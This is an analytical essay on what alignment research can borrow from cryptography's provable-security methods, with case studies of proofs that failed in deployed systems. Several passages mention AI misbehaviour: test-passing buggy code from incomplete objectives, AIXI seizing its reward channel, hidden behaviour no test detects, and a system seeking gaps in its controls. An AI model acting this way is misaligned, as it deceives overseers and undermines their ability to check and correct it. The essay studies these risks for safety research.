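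A better proof could not lower the bound much, because a known attack comes close to it. The adversary always submits a string of zeros on the left and a different string each time on the right, then waits for *r* to repeat. When it does, the second parts of the two ciphertexts are equal if the game is encrypting the left-hand messages, and different otherwise. The adversary's advantage equals the probability of a repeat, which is about 39% in the 64-bit case. Bellare and colleagues analyse a version of the scheme for longer messages, where a similar attack achieves at least 0.316 times their upper bound.

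The bound also shows how to improve the scheme. If Alice uses a message counter for *r* instead of choosing it at random, *r* cannot repeat until she has used all 2<sup>*n*</sup> values, and the bound falls to 2*δ*. Intuition is a poor guide to such changes. Various books suggested using a counter as the starting value in cipher block chaining, another common method, which XORs that value with the message before applying the cipher. Bellare and colleagues point out that this breaks it, because an adversary who knows the next counter value can choose a message that forces a repeated input.

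### Concrete and asymptotic security

The bound above is a concrete security bound, which gives a number for each *n* and *q*. The first definitions of security were asymptotic. A scheme is asymptotically secure if every adversary whose running time is polynomial in *n* has a negligible advantage, which means the advantage eventually falls below 1/*n*<sup>*c*</sup> for every constant *c*. The repeat term passes this test because *q*² grows polynomially while 2<sup>*n*+1</sup> grows exponentially. But passing the test only shows that the scheme is safe for large enough *n*. The concrete bound is needed to show that 128 bits are enough for a trillion messages and that 64 bits are too few for four billion.

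The asymptotic definition also doesn't apply directly to a cipher like DES, which has a fixed size. Rogaway thinks asymptotic language helped to drive theorists and practitioners apart, to the point where they attended different conferences. He and Mihir Bellare dropped it so that they could analyse the schemes people used in practice. One of his examples is a standard way of authenticating messages with AES. If an attacker sees a billion authenticated messages of one kilobyte each, its chance of forging another exceeds the insecurity of AES by at most 2<sup>−55</sup>.

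A recent result shows how much the two kinds of security can differ. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found with an unreleased AI model, for certain problems about structured lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Two American standards designed to resist quantum computers, ML-KEM for agreeing on encryption keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures, rely on problems of this kind. The algorithm is a large asymptotic advance because its running time is quasi-polynomial, which is only a little worse than polynomial. But a panel of cryptographers found that even 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the standards, according to IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* (2026). The algorithm's asymptotic advantage also depends on the lattice's individual building blocks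 getting larger, whereas the standards keep the blocks at a fixed size and use more of them for higher security.

### Comparison with a trusted party

For many tasks, it is hard to find a single game that captures everything users want. Suppose several bidders want to hold a sealed auction over a network without an auctioneer. The protocol should hide the losing bids, prevent anyone from basing a bid on someone else's, and announce the right price. It may also need to meet requirements that nobody has thought of, so a list of requirements could be as incomplete as a list of attacks.

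Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson introduced a way round this in 1987. Their method describes an ideal process in which every bidder hands a bid to an incorruptible auctioneer, who announces the result. The real protocol is secure if any harm an attacker can do to it is also possible in the ideal process. A dishonest bidder can still bid any amount and learn the announced price, because a perfect auctioneer would allow both, but an attack that achieves anything more counts as a break.

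To prove security in this sense, a cryptographer constructs a simulator, a program that reproduces the effects of the real attack in the ideal process. *How To Simulate It* (Lindell, 2017) explains the idea with encryption. Because an attacker may already know something about the message, such as that it is in English, the definition compares an attacker who receives the ciphertext with one who does not. The second attacker can do almost as well as the first by running a copy of it on an encryption of zeros. If the copy behaved noticeably differently on this fake input, it could tell an encryption of the message from an encryption of zeros, and a reduction would turn it into an attack on the hardness assumption.

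The comparison with an ideal process also helps with combining secure parts. There are several ways to combine a method for keeping a message private with a method for proving who sent it, and some of them fail. Cryptographers long had a separate definition for each goal and assumed that anyone who wanted both could use both methods. Nobody defined the combined goal until about 2000. When the US National Security Agency then released a scheme for it, Rogaway broke the scheme in less than a day, which he credits to his understanding of the definition.

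Protocols can also interfere with one another. Some natural protocols are secure in isolation but fail when an attacker coordinates an attack on just two copies running at once. *Universally Composable Security* (Canetti, 2001) addresses this by adding an "environment", an algorithm that represents everything outside the protocol, including its users and other protocols. The environment supplies the protocol's inputs and receives its outputs. It can also exchange information with the attacker throughout the run, whereas earlier definitions allowed no contact between them during that time. A protocol is secure if, for every attacker, there is a simulator such that no environment can distinguish the real protocol from the ideal process.

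This is why the proofs compose. Suppose engineers prove a large trading system secure on the assumption that it calls a trusted auctioneer, then replace the auctioneer with a protocol that meets Canetti's definition. If the rest of the system then behaved noticeably differently, it would be an environment that can distinguish the protocol from the auctioneer, which the definition rules out. The engineers can replace other trusted parties one at a time in the same way, adding up the small errors. They can analyse each protocol alone and still rely on it in settings nobody foresaw. The general framework is complex, however. Rogaway called it an important advance but found its definitions long, hard to understand and less intuitive than ones written for a particular task.

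### What remains unproved

Nobody has proved a scheme of this kind secure without relying on an unproven assumption, even against the attacks that the game describes. The worked proof shows that the encryption is about as secure as *F*, but gives no evidence that *F* is secure. An adversary with unlimited time can try every key, so a full proof would have to show that no method is much faster. Such a proof, at least in the asymptotic sense, would also establish that P ≠ NP, the famous unproven conjecture that some puzzles are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. Encryption can do without an assumption only if the key is as long as all the messages together, which is rarely practical.

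The evidence for a hardness assumption is that many people have tried and failed to solve the problem. Before 1982, cryptographers had the same kind of evidence for the security of whole schemes. The improvement is that many schemes now depend on a few simply stated problems, so cryptanalysts can concentrate on those.

Evidence that a lattice problem is hard can still weaken. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that the new quantum algorithm lowered Anthropic's long-term confidence in structured lattices, while three companion papers raised its confidence in unstructured ones. Structured lattices also face new attacks that need no quantum computer and take slightly less than exponential time. According to IT-Administrator, these attacks build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture that certain logic problems cannot be solved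 in less than exponential time. The reductions to lattice problems remain valid, but they give less assurance of security if the problems are easier than people thought. The panel that reviewed Anthropic's result recommends combining schemes based on different mathematics, so that a single failed assumption does not expose everything.

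## Which parts of the cryptographic method fit alignment

Alignment researchers who rely on testing are in much the same position as cryptographers before 1982, since a system may behave well in every situation they try and badly in one they didn't think of. They also want to know about systems more powerful than any that exist, which nobody can test. Theoretical computer scientists are used to studying dangers before they appear. For example, cryptographers designed standards to resist quantum computers before anyone had built one large enough to break the old standards.

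Kosoy hopes that a proof would leave only a model's assumptions open to doubt. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* she adds that a rigorous, strongly supported conjecture could play a similar role, as it does in cryptography. She expects a theory to help even people who never calculate with it, much as the concepts of heat and work help engineers think about engines. She also warns that a provably secure protocol does not protect someone who uses their birthday as a password. A theorem about AI likewise depends on its assumptions, and checking that a real system satisfies them might require physics, cognitive science or evolutionary biology.

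Critics who favour experiments reply that most of computer security does not depend on proofs. Security engineers rarely expect an airtight guarantee and work instead to make attacks harder, and a proof about encryption does not cover how people look after their keys. These points are partly answered by the fact that the search for rigorous guarantees produced much of the encryption those engineers rely on. The critics also argue that theory explains far less about deep learning than about ciphers. This objection is harder to answer, and how much it matters depends on which part of the cryptographic method one wants to borrow.

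### Defining success

Anyone can tell who has won the encryption game, because the adversary's guess is either right or wrong. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) defines similar games for AI agents built on language models. It treats a system as a set of training algorithms, which turn data into a model, and an inference algorithm, which produces a result from a prompt and some context.

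In the completeness game, nobody interferes with the system. An efficient algorithm that can read the available training data, but not the model, picks a prompt and some context. The system is 99% complete if, for every such algorithm, its result is acceptable at least 99% of the time. The security game adds an adversary. Its advantage is the rate at which it gets an unacceptable result, minus the 1% that the definition of completeness already allows.

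Villa and colleagues assume that there is a rule, called φ, that determines which results are acceptable. They write that no algorithm can define correctness or usefulness for a general-purpose system. For example, if you ask an assistant about your next meeting, the answer "it is the one after your current meeting" is correct but useless. Users, developers and regulators may also want different versions of φ.

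The missing rule is a problem for proofs too. The encryption proof works because a program can check whether the adversary guessed correctly. A similar reduction for AI agents would have to check whether the adversary had obtained an unacceptable result. If only a careful human judge can do that, the reduction is no longer an algorithm, so an assumption about what algorithms cannot do no longer applies to it.

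Definitions can still reveal conflicting requirements. Under one common definition of confidentiality, an adversary chooses all but one of the training examples and two candidates for the last one, then sees the trained model and guesses which candidate was in the data. Villa and colleagues prove that a classifier secure in this sense cannot tell cats from dogs.

A very strict limit on each picture's influence leaves little room to learn. Suppose that changing one picture's label can alter the chance of any observable outcome by at most one in ten million. Reversing every label in a training set of a million pictures then alters it by at most one in ten. A classifier trained on entirely wrong labels would call a cat a cat almost as often as one trained on the right labels, so neither can have learned much. A looser limit, such as one in a thousand per picture, allows more learning. Villa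 and colleagues would rather protect only the confidential data, by removing it before training or by having φ reject results that reveal it. But a person or another AI system then has to identify that data.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses the idea of a trusted party instead. Deciding whether an agent's action is authorised requires knowing which inputs caused it, where those inputs came from, and which objectives guided the agent. In the framework, imaginary oracles answer these questions perfectly. Cryptographers can replace a trusted auctioneer with a protocol that provably does the same job, but nobody has such a replacement for these oracles, because the answers lie in the workings of a neural network. In practice, the framework is useful for showing which oracles a given defence approximates well and which it ignores.

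### The adversary

Villa and colleagues list four powers that an adversary might have: seeing the model, adding to its training data, adding to its context, and querying it. Designers can choose which combination of these powers to prove security against. The game also excludes trivial wins, so an adversary who trains a system on the claim that elephants can fly does not win when the system repeats it.

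This part of the method suits attacks by outsiders, but in alignment the possible adversary is the system itself. Alice and Bob can keep secrets from an eavesdropper because they have a key that the eavesdropper lacks, but developers have no key that makes a model obey them. Cryptographers also state the adversary's powers before they prove anything, whereas developers often find out what a model can do only after training it.

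It is also unclear whether there will be an adversary, since a well-aligned system would not be one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, nevertheless wants alignment researchers to have a "security mindset", the habit of asking how a design could fail and presuming that it will. Pope (2023) disagrees in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*. He argues that machine learning, like most fields, is unlike computer security, because security engineers face opponents who think about how to beat them and the mathematics that governs training is not such an opponent. He adds that people don't bring a security mindset to most of what they do, including raising children.

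One reply is that training can find flaws without any intent to find them. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) gives the example of a model that writes code to pass a set of tests. The code may pass them all and still contain a subtle bug, because the model was optimising an incomplete criterion. More capable models can exploit subtler gaps. Pope's side of the argument can answer that a large pretrained model already captures fairly well what people usually mean, so training it further is not a blind search through every possible way to cheat.

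Both sides seem partly right. Optimisation is a good reason to search for worst cases, but training will not necessarily find them. The simplex algorithm, a standard method for planning problems such as scheduling, takes exponential time on its worst inputs but is fast on almost everything people give it. A worst-case guarantee would hold whether or not training finds the worst cases, but it may be unattainable where a weaker guarantee would have been enough.

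Some theorists build the conflict into their models. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) mostly treats helpfulness and harmlessness as a zero-sum game between two players, but allows that other trade-offs, perhaps including some that involve truthfulness, may need a different kind of game.

### Many requirements instead of one definition

If nobody can write down the whole goal, one alternative is to write down many parts of it. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose treating alignment as a generalisation problem, where the question is whether a system that satisfies the requirements used in training also satisfies requirements that were not used in training.

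Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua illustrate this with a self-driving car that learns to imitate human drivers. Many people roll slowly through stop signs, so a car that imitated them perfectly would break the law. A car could also improve its average score by predicting more exactly where people steer on wide, empty roads, while getting worse at handling rare hazards. They therefore give each requirement its own measure of error, range of situations and pass threshold. Once the car imitates people well enough on ordinary roads, further improvement there cannot make up for hitting things. The aim is to minimise the probability that the car fails a requirement drawn at random from the population of requirements.

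One of their theorems shows how much testing can establish. Suppose errors lie between 0 and 1, and a system fails more than 1% of requirements by more than 0.05. Testers draw requirements at random and check the system on 139 fresh examples for each, which is enough to catch a failure of that size at least half the time. Each draw therefore has at least a 0.5% chance of revealing a failure, and the chance that the system passes 922 draws in a row is below 1%. The procedure uses about 128,000 examples and works for any system, however it was trained.

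Here the developers do have something like a secret key. The guarantee holds only if the system is fixed before the testers draw the requirements. If developers use the results to choose or adjust the system, they need fresh requirements to test it again.

However, testers would need over nine million requirements to bring the failure rate down from 1% to one in a million. The encryption proof limited the risk from repeated random numbers to about one in 560 trillion, and matching that by testing would take about five quadrillion requirements. Cryptographers reach such figures because they can calculate the probability of a repeat without observing any. The testing theorem also assumes that requirements are drawn at random, whereas a cryptographer would let an adversary pick them.

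Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also prove something closer to a reduction. They assume that some single model meets practically every requirement by some margin, and that ordinary training can find a nearly optimal model for any weighted mixture of the requirements. Their method repeatedly trains a model and then gives more weight to the requirements that model did badly on. In use, the system picks one of these models at random each time. Averaged over the models, it meets every training requirement. With 1,000 requirements and a margin of 0.1, the theorem requires about 37,000 rounds of training to reach 99% confidence, though fewer might be enough in practice. The guarantee allows individual models in the collection to fail, and it does not extend to requirements outside the training set.

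Villa and colleagues give a composition theorem similar in spirit to Canetti's. One model proposes results and another filters them. If each meets its own standard, such as helpfulness for the first and harmlessness for the filter, the combination meets both. Designers can therefore analyse the two models separately. When the filter rejects a result, the user gets an empty one, so the definition of φ must specify whether a refusal counts as helpful. But the theorem assumes that both trained models are secure, whereas a chain of cryptographic reductions ends at a well-studied problem, such as factoring.

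The larger open question is where the population of requirements should come from. All of Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's guarantees are relative to this population, and a thousand near-duplicate requirements may miss something important. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI agent could generate requirements, though it might share blind spots with the system under test. The problem of defining the goal is now smaller and more practical, but still unsolved.

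### Assumptions and years of attack

Years of failed attacks are good evidence for a hardness assumption partly because a successful attack would be easy to recognise. Anyone who claims to have factored a large number can publish the factors, and others can check the claim by multiplying them.

The assumptions in alignment theory are newer than those in cryptography and harder to attack. Kosoy's Hippocratic scheme, for instance, depends on how likely the user is to do something disastrous in the next hour. That probability varies between people and from day to day, and no single experiment could settle it. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's assumption about training is more precise, but it covers every mixture of requirements that the method might produce, and they do not claim that today's training methods always satisfy it.

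Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, thinks people should bring more of that field's caution to philosophy, including metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and what could make them true. In *Please, Don't Roll Your Own Metaethics* he recalls an internship in the cryptography department of a large software company. Someone in another department had invented a random number generator for a product, ignoring the standard advice to use an established one. Dai's boss felt he had to show it was insecure, so he gave Dai the job of breaking it.

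A commenter under *Please, Don't Roll Your Own Metaethics* objects that "don't roll your own" is good advice for software engineers but bad advice for researchers, who would stop inventing things if they followed it. Dai replies that he doesn't object to new ideas, only to people becoming so confident in their own that they would deploy them where the consequences are large.

The advice is sensible for alignment, but harder to follow than in cryptography. Developers who are told not to invent a theory of human values have no well-tested one to use instead, whereas programmers can use a cipher that has survived decades of attack. Critics also usually cannot refute a theory of values as decisively as Dai's department could break a generator.

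Even unrealistic formal models help people attack alignment definitions in public. AIXI's goal is precise enough for people to work out that AIXI would seize its own reward channel, and its defenders could not reply that they had meant something else. Alignment theorists can therefore begin to build a record of such attacks, though it will take time to become as long as cryptography's.

### Proving what cannot work

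Theory can also show that a goal is unattainable, or at least expensive. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, models alignment as a conversation among *N* agents, some human and some artificial. They have *M* objectives, each of which gives every possible state of the world a rating between 0 and 1. The agents start with different beliefs and exchange messages until, with high probability, their expected ratings differ by at most *ε*. Nayebi proves that in the worst case the number of bits they must exchange is at least proportional to

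$$M\,N^2\log(1/\varepsilon)$$

The logarithm is roughly the number of bits needed to state a rating to the required precision. The bound holds even if the agents are perfectly rational, have unlimited computing power and never lie. Nayebi concludes that alignment in practice can only be harder, and that encoding all human values is intractable.

With ten agents, 1,000 objectives and a tolerance of 1%, the formula for the bound gives about 660,000 bits, ignoring the constant of proportionality. That is 83 kilobytes, less than a typical photograph. The bound becomes impossibly large only if there are vastly more objectives. In Nayebi's extreme case, every state of the world needs its own objective, and a world with 100 yes-or-no features has about 10<sup>30</sup> states. Under extra assumptions about how the agents communicate, he proves a stronger bound that grows with the number of states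 even when there are few objectives.

The theorem also doesn't fully support his argument that practice can only be harder. Its agents are a best case, but its objectives and starting beliefs are a worst case, because he proves only that agreement is this hard for some choice of them. Real human values may be much easier to agree on, just as real scheduling problems are easier than the ones on which the simplex algorithm is very slow.

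A reader of *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility*, Nayebi's summary of his results, also objects that a language model might learn most of what there is to know about human values from its training text, and then need only a short pointer to them. Nayebi answers that the model still has to resolve the same ambiguity during training, so the bound applies wherever the bits come from. The reader agrees but points out that 30 trillion tokens of text contain about 10<sup>15</sup> bits, so some bits are far easier to obtain than others. This seems right. The bound applies to the total amount of information, but the practical bottleneck is probably how much of it must come from careful human judgement.

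Nayebi advises aiming for a short list of values that nearly everyone can accept. His main candidate is corrigibility, a system's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. He splits it into a few objectives that the system must satisfy in strict order of priority, with the user's task last. One commenter worries that such a system would never get past its first objective unless it was certain it had met it. Nayebi replies that the safety objectives cover only the system's next step, so satisfying them does not require predicting the distant future.

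*Information Theory and Cryptography*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, invites researchers to prove limits on what AI systems can hide, reveal or prove about their behaviour. Working protocols would be directly useful, and impossibility results would help researchers avoid approaches that cannot work. Cryptographers have already shown that, under standard hardness assumptions, some models can contain hidden behaviour that no feasible test would detect. Alignment theorists can build on these assumptions, which have withstood years of attempts to break them, but in this area they help whoever is hiding the behaviour.

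### Control theory as an alternative

Alignment research could also borrow methods from control theory, which studies how to keep a changing system near a target by measuring and correcting it, as an autopilot does with an aircraft. Perrier (2025) argues in *Out of Control* that alignment research should rely on this theory, because too much existing work consists of observations about particular models that are hard to compare or generalise. He divides an AI system and its surroundings into ten layers, from hardware up to society, so that researchers can say where each safeguard acts and how it affects the others. For example, poor training data in one layer can undermine a good output filter in the next.

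He illustrates the approach with a toy model of two layers:

$$w_{t+1}=w_t-u_t+\xi_t,\qquad y_t=c^{\top}w_t+v_t$$

Here *w* stands for the network's weights, *u* for the correction the training algorithm applies, and *ξ* for the noise from training on small batches of data. The output *y* is a score for the model's behaviour, such as toxicity. The vector *c* gives the effect of each weight on the score, and *v* is further noise.

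If the training algorithm can fully correct the weights at every step, they differ from their ideal values only by the latest noise. Suppose that noise typically shifts the score by 3 points, and independent output noise typically shifts it by 4. Their combined effect is then typically √(3² + 4²) = 5 points. The score will stay within 10 points of its target about 95% of the time, a guarantee that requires neither a secret key nor a hostile opponent.

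Control theory requires an accurate model of the system. Perrier's example takes *c* as known and the same everywhere, whereas in a real network the effect of one weight depends on all the others in ways that nobody can write down. He expects the objection that formal control is infeasible for such systems, and answers that stochastic control, which deals with random systems, already allows for uncertainty and aims for safety with high probability instead of certainty. But one still has to know roughly how large the uncertainty is. Robust control similarly guarantees stability as long as disturbances stay within a stated limit, and an AI system that was looking for gaps in its controls might exceed that limit. For that case Perrier turns to game theory, which brings back the problem of describing the adversary.

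Specifying the target is difficult in control theory too. A toxicity score only approximates what people want, and holding the score steady does not make the approximation better. Control theory is better suited to Perrier's lowest layers, where engineers already use it to regulate voltages and schedule computing jobs. The quantities there are few and easy to measure, and everyone agrees on what they should be.

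## How proved systems have failed once built

Cryptographers have spent more than forty years proving schemes secure, building them, and watching others attack them. Their record is the best available evidence of how a proved guarantee can fail to hold in a running system. *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2019) collects failures in every part of a security argument, from the description of the protocol to the proof itself. In all but one of the main cases below, the mathematics was correct.

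### The model left out a channel

The key-agreement standard ML-KEM, which its designers call Kyber, protects against an adversary who sends altered ciphertexts to see how the receiver responds. After decrypting, the receiver re-encrypts the result and checks that it matches the ciphertext it received. If it doesn't, the receiver produces a fake key that looks like a real one, so the adversary learns nothing from the response. The security argument covers adversaries who see only such responses.

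A real device also takes time to respond. Kyber's decryption includes divisions by 3329, and a processor's division instruction takes longer for some numbers than for others. The programmers of the official reference code had taken care to avoid steps whose timing depends on secrets. They could reasonably expect the compiler, which translates source code into processor instructions, to replace division by a fixed number with multiplication, which is faster and varies less in timing. But Bernstein, Bhargavan and colleagues (2025) found in *KyberSlash* that a common compiler setting for producing smaller programs generally turns this replacement off. Their attack on a Raspberry Pi 2 recovered the secret key within four hours in all ten trials. On a small microcontroller, an attack on a related division took less than four minutes.

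That related division happens when the receiver encrypts the message again to check whether the ciphertext was altered, so the check that protects Kyber also created a second leak. Koblitz and Menezes had warned that changes made for the sake of a proof can create weaknesses outside the model, particularly when they complicate a protocol.

Maintainers quickly patched the affected libraries, but similar faults keep appearing. *Systematic Timing Leakage Analysis of NIST PQDSS Candidates* (2025), a survey of proposed signature standards, reports 26 timing issues, five of which the developers had already fixed. When Velvindron (2026), in *ML-DSA implementation CVE CVE-2026-22705*, pointed out a flaw in one implementation of the ML-DSA signature standard, a maintainer replied that an automatic check added after KyberSlash had missed it. Dong and Guo (2026), in *Breaking Optimized HQC*, found that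 compilers had added secret-dependent steps to official code for HQC, another key-agreement scheme chosen for standardisation, although the source code contained none. They recovered a key from less than ten seconds of measurements taken by another program on the same machine.

These failures are consistent with the proofs, which concern the relation between inputs and outputs. Timing depends on the compiled program and the processor that runs it, so even a perfect check of the source code would have missed the faults that compilers introduced.

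A model can also omit part of the protocol's own behaviour. In *Breaking and Provably Repairing the SSH Authenticated Encryption Scheme*, Bellare, Kohno and Namprempre (2002) studied SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers. They found its standard encryption method theoretically insecure and proved several modified versions secure. In their model, the receiver takes in a complete packet of data and returns either the message or a single error symbol.

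A real SSH server doesn't know where a packet ends until it decrypts the first block, which contains the packet's length. It then waits for that much data to arrive before checking whether anyone has tampered with the packet. *Plaintext Recovery Attacks Against SSH* (Albrecht, Paterson and Watson, 2009) showed that an attacker could pass off a piece of someone's encrypted traffic as the start of a new packet. The amount of data the server then waited for revealed part of the original message. The 2002 model left out both the length field and the waiting.

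Albrecht and his co-authors demonstrated the attack on OpenSSH, which with its derivatives accounted for more than 80% of SSH implementations. Each attempt broke the connection and had about one chance in 262,000 of revealing 32 bits. They attacked the standard method, which nobody had proved secure, but they argued that one of the proved versions, implemented in the obvious way, would be at least as vulnerable. If a user sent the same password in every connection, an attacker could recover 32 bits of it with certainty after at most 16,400 connections.

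Three of the other proved versions resist the attack, but the 2002 proofs gave no reason to prefer them. OpenSSH responded by making one of the three, counter mode, its first choice. Paterson and Watson (2010) then proved in *Plaintext-Dependent Decryption* that counter mode is secure in a model that includes the SSH and OpenSSH features that the attack had exploited.

A better model doesn't always prevent further attacks. Koblitz and Menezes give the example of TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic. A proof about its basic encryption method appeared in 2001, and an attack involving the same method followed in 2003. The designers changed the protocol in 2006, and other researchers proved the new version secure in 2011, but a timing attack appeared in 2013. Each attack used details that the preceding proof had left out. The designers dropped the method in the 2018 version of TLS.

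### The idealised component had no real counterpart

A hash function turns any amount of data into a short string that serves as its fingerprint. Many proofs replace it with a random oracle, an imaginary function that returns a random string for each new input and the same string whenever that input is repeated.

Treating a hash function as a random oracle goes further than treating a cipher as a pseudorandom function, because the adversary doesn't know the cipher's key, whereas a hash function typically has no secret key and anyone can read its code. No real hash function is a random oracle, and Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi constructed protocols that are secure with a random oracle but insecure with every actual hash function. Many cryptographers went on using the random oracle model because these protocols had been designed to fail.

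Random oracles are commonly used in systems that let a powerful computer, the prover, convince a weaker one that it has run a program correctly. In the basic version, the weaker computer asks random questions, each after the prover has committed to part of its answer. A cheating prover will probably fail because it cannot prepare for the questions. The Fiat-Shamir method removes this exchange by having the prover calculate each question as a hash of everything it has committed to so far. If the hash is a random oracle, the prover still cannot predict or steer the questions.

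Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025), in *How to Prove False Statements*, attacked a standard system of this kind based on the GKR protocol. For any hash function, they could construct a program and a convincing proof of a false statement about its output. The attack works because the program can calculate the hash function and so predict the questions. It could not do this with a random oracle, which has no code to copy. They also showed that any program can be rewritten, without changing its outputs, so that a cheat can "prove" any output for it. Any guarantee would therefore have to depend on how a program is written as well as on what it computes.

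A 2025 blog post about the result, *how to prove false statements part 2*, warns that ideal models sometimes create confidence in schemes that are totally insecure in reality. In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, Bruce Schneier calls the attack exciting in theory but doubts that it will lead to real-world breaks, because the situations involved are still highly contrived. The attack's immediate effect was therefore to weaken the general argument for the method. Alignment theory has the same kind of gap, since a theorem about agents that share a reflective oracle does not by itself apply to agents that use a program instead.

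### The proof was wrong

OCB2 is a method for keeping messages private and detecting tampering. Phillip Rogaway published it in 2004 with a proof that it did both, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) adopted it in 2009. According to Koblitz and Menezes, researchers found practical attacks on it in 2018.

Inoue, Iwata and colleagues (2019), in *Cryptanalysis of OCB2*, traced the fault in OCB2 to one step in its proof. OCB2 uses a block cipher in two slightly different ways. Rogaway's theorem about combining them was valid, but it required that nobody could make the system use both ways at the same position in a message. The proof of OCB2 overlooked that an attacker could break this condition by submitting altered ciphertexts. An attacker could therefore forge messages and, in some circumstances, read them. ISO removed OCB2 from its standard. The mistake didn't affect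 the earlier and later versions of OCB.

This failure differs from the others because the claimed theorem was false even for the idealised scheme. For fourteen years the method's users had no guarantee, and neither they nor its designer knew it. Rogaway is one of the field's most careful writers on definitions, so the mistake is hard to blame on an unusually careless author.

Koblitz and Menezes list ten other important security claims whose proofs contained errors, seven of them published in the proceedings of the two most prestigious conferences. They blame the rush to meet conference deadlines and the common practice of putting proofs in appendices that reviewers are not expected to read. They also cite the growth in cryptography papers, from fewer than four a week on the main online archive in 2002 to about 24 a week in 2018. Sometimes other researchers can repair a faulty proof, perhaps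 with a weaker bound, but some schemes turn out to be completely insecure.

A proof checker such as Lean would have helped with OCB2, because it does not accept a theorem's conclusion until someone has shown that the conditions hold. AI systems have made machine-checked proofs much easier to write since Koblitz and Menezes expressed doubts about them. But one of those doubts still applies, because a checker can confirm that a conclusion follows from a model but not that the model matches the system. In 2019 researchers found an attack on an option in the latest version of TLS. Both automated and handwritten analyses had covered that option but had left out a relevant possibility.

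### The hardness estimate was wrong

HAWK was a candidate American standard for digital signatures that could resist quantum computers. Its designers had related the difficulty of forging a signature to the difficulty of finding short vectors in a disguised version of a very simple lattice. Experts had reviewed it for two years and found no serious weakness.

In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026), Anthropic reported an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. Its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found the attack in 60 hours at a cost of about $100,000. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each additional bit doubles the attacker's work. Halving a strength of 128 bits, for example, cuts the work from 2<sup>128</sup> steps to 2<sup>64</sup>, a factor of about 18 billion billion. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the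 next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026).

Such an attack can leave the reduction valid and undermine only the estimate of hardness, which was based on the best attacks known at the time. Koblitz and Menezes describe a similar failure in MQDSS, another proposed signature scheme. Its designers had an asymptotic proof and chose key sizes for 128 bits of security, but other researchers found a way to forge signatures in about 2<sup>95</sup> operations. The attack still took exponential time, so it didn't contradict the proof.

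New and unusual assumptions are especially risky. Koblitz and Menezes point out that researchers have little reason to study a problem that matters only to one proof. If they solve it, the scheme may survive, and its supporters can produce another proof based on a slightly different assumption. For example, cryptographers built many protocols on a new construction called a multilinear map, and researchers refuted all four versions of the assumption behind it.

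HAWK's failure also suggests that the number of years a problem has been open is a poor measure of how well people have tested it. The amount and variety of effort matter more, and AI can now add a great deal of both in a few days. This makes earlier failures to break a scheme less reassuring, but it also lets designers test a new assumption much more thoroughly before anyone relies on it. HAWK had not been deployed, so its designers lost their candidate but no users were exposed.

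### The program ran a different algorithm

The clearest recent example of this failure comes from machine learning. Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn about one person from the result of a calculation on many people's data. Let *D* and *D*′ be two sets of data that differ in one person's record, and let *M* be a training procedure that uses randomness. *M* is (*ε*, *δ*)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible results,

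$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

The number *ε* limits the privacy loss, and *δ* allows a small chance of exceeding that limit. If *ε* is 0.1 and *δ* is negligible, one person's record can make any result at most about 11% more likely.

The usual way to train a neural network privately is to update it using small batches of data, limit how much each record can affect an update, and add random noise. Uncertainty about which batches contained a particular record also improves privacy. The standard proof assumes that the program decides independently, for each record and each batch, whether to include it. This makes batches vary in size, which slows some hardware. Many developers therefore shuffle the data and divide it into equal batches, but still report the privacy loss calculated for independent sampling.

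The two procedures look similar, but shuffling into equal batches makes each record's placement depend on the others, while independent sampling does not. If you know where all the other shuffled records went, you also know where the last one went, because only one batch has room for it.

Chua, Ghazi and colleagues showed how much this can matter in *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (2024). In one of their examples, the program goes through the data once in 10,000 batches, and the standard deviation of the noise is half the largest effect a record can have. With *δ* at one in a million, the privacy loss *ε* is at most about 2 under independent sampling but at least about 11 under shuffling. These values make the factor *e*<sup>*ε*</sup> roughly 7 and 60,000 respectively.

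In *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024) measured how much information training leaks by trying to detect whether a particular record had been used. They tested a worst case, in which the other records are chosen to expose the target. The privacy of models trained with shuffling had been overstated by up to a factor of four. Two common variations on shuffling leaked up to ten times as much as the reported guarantee allowed. The gap was much smaller in some settings, so a developer cannot correct for it by multiplying every reported number by four.

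Researchers have since changed the program to suit the mathematics. *Balls-and-Bins Sampling for DP-SGD* (Chua et al., 2025) describes a method that puts each record into one randomly chosen batch without fixing the batch size. This is almost as easy to program as shuffling, and in practical settings it gives privacy similar to or better than independent sampling. *Privacy Amplification by Random Allocation* (Feldman and Shenfeld, 2025) proves a related guarantee. Like shuffling, both methods use each record exactly once, so the problem with shuffling must come from the fixed batch size.

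A simplification in a proof can have the same effect as a shortcut in a program. Koblitz and Menezes give the example of Bluetooth. When two devices pair, each sends the other a point on a curve, and their owner compares short codes to check that nobody has interfered. In 2009 Yehuda Lindell proved the procedure secure in a version where the codes depend on both coordinates of each point, but in real devices they depended on only one. Nine years later, Biham and Neumann showed that an attacker could change the other coordinate without altering the codes, and learn the devices' secret key about a quarter of the time. The attack would almost never have worked on the version Lindell analysed.

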